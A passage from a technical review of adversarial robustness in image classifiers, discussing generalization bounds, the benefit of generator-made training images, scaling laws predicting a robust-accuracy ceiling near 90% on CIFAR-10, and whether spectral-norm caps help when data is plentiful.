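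$$\text{robust error on new photographs}\ \le\ \text{robust error on the generated images}+\frac{c}{\sqrt m}+d(P,Q),$$

where $c$ depends on the class of networks. More generated images shrink the second term but not the third. For photographs $d(P,Q)$ may be close to 1, so the inequality is useful for its form and not for its value.

The stricter lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues holds for every learning method that starts from $n$ samples, including training a generator on those samples and then a classifier on its output. Generated samples therefore cannot overcome the bound in the Gaussian model, however many are used. New unlabelled samples can, because they add information about $\theta^*$.

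Generated images still help on CIFAR-10 because adversarial training makes poor use of the original 50,000 images by memorizing them. New images make memorization harder, and the generator's design adds assumptions about what images look like. Gowal and colleagues found that even unrealistic images drawn from a Gaussian distribution improved robustness. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* lists three conditions under which generated data help: the network that labels the images is accurate, the generator rarely produces images that fool this network, and the generator produces realistic images often enough.

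Wang and colleagues found that the benefit of generated images depended on the generator's own training data. On TinyImageNet, a small subset of the ImageNet photographs, a classifier trained without generated images had 21.6% robust accuracy. Adding a million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet raised this to 23.4%. Using a million images from a generator trained on all of ImageNet instead raised it to 31.3%.

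### Scaling laws and the ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robust loss depends on the number of parameters $p$, the number of training images $n$ and the quality of the images. They trained eight wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images, using seven generator settings. One of their formulas is

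$$\text{loss}\ \approx\ \frac{A}{p^{a}}+\frac{B_q}{n^{b}}+E_q ,$$

where $B_q$ and $E_q$ depend on image quality and the loss combines clean and attacked test images. It also predicted the loss for two generator settings that they had left out of the fit.

$E_q$ is the loss that remains with unlimited parameters and images. It is 0.56 for one of the paper's best generators and 0.48 for a hypothetical perfect generator. Like $d(P,Q)$ in the inequality above, the 0.08 difference comes from imperfect images, and adding more of them doesn't remove it.

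In nearly all of these runs, the network saw each image only once, so its loss on an image just before training on it is a fair estimate of its loss on new images from the same generator. By this measure, there is no generalization gap on the generator's distribution, however large the weight norms are. Robust test error must come from the network's limited fit, the difference between generated and real images, or the attacked images themselves.

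The formula suggests that $p$ and $n$ should grow at about the same rate. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that the best earlier network was too large for its amount of data. With the same computing budget, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the earlier one, with 267 million, reached 70.7%. Their best network, trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.7% under AutoAttack and 93.7% on clean images. A network trained without any original CIFAR-10 images reached 71.7% under AutoAttack.

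They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however much data and computing power the training uses. To find out why, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best network. Assuming people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, human accuracy would average 90.5%. In 727 cases, the attack seemed to have destroyed the evidence for the original label or created a clear picture of another class. A network can fit such images in its training set only by memorizing their labels, so one with 100% robust training accuracy would probably have a generalization gap of at least 10 points even with unlimited data. The study is small, however, and the labellers were not independent.

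Later research has looked for gains from sources other than more images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains the classifier both to classify images and to match a diffusion model's internal representations, and reports consistent improvements across settings and data sets.

### Weight norms when images are plentiful

No published experiment appears to vary both a spectral cap and the amount of training data. Carmon et al., Wang et al. and Bartoldson et al. all kept weight decay at $5\times10^{-4}$, a tenth of the strength that Rice et al. found best without extra images. Kim et al. varied the use of extra data across their 1,344 networks, but measured the norms without capping them.

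In the spectral bound, more training data and smaller spectral norms both lower the penalty, so one can substitute for the other. For a ten-layer network with unchanged margins, reducing every spectral norm by 21% lowers the penalty as much as using 100 times as much data. Capping the norms should therefore help less as $n$ grows, because the penalty is already smaller.

The law of robustness is consistent with this. With the law's constant set to 1, a network with 267 million parameters needs a Lipschitz constant of about 0.8 to fit the noise in 50,000 labels and about 24 to fit the noise in 50 million. Adding data therefore discourages memorization by itself, so a cap that works by preventing memorization has less to prevent.

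A cap might still help when the generated images are poor. Bartoldson and colleagues needed a separate term in one of their formulas because networks overfitted sooner on low-quality images, and a cap could limit how closely a network fits the generator's mistakes. But a cap could do more harm with added data than on small data sets, where uncapped networks have much higher training accuracy than test accuracy. When the two are nearly equal, any loss of training accuracy lowers test accuracy by almost as much.
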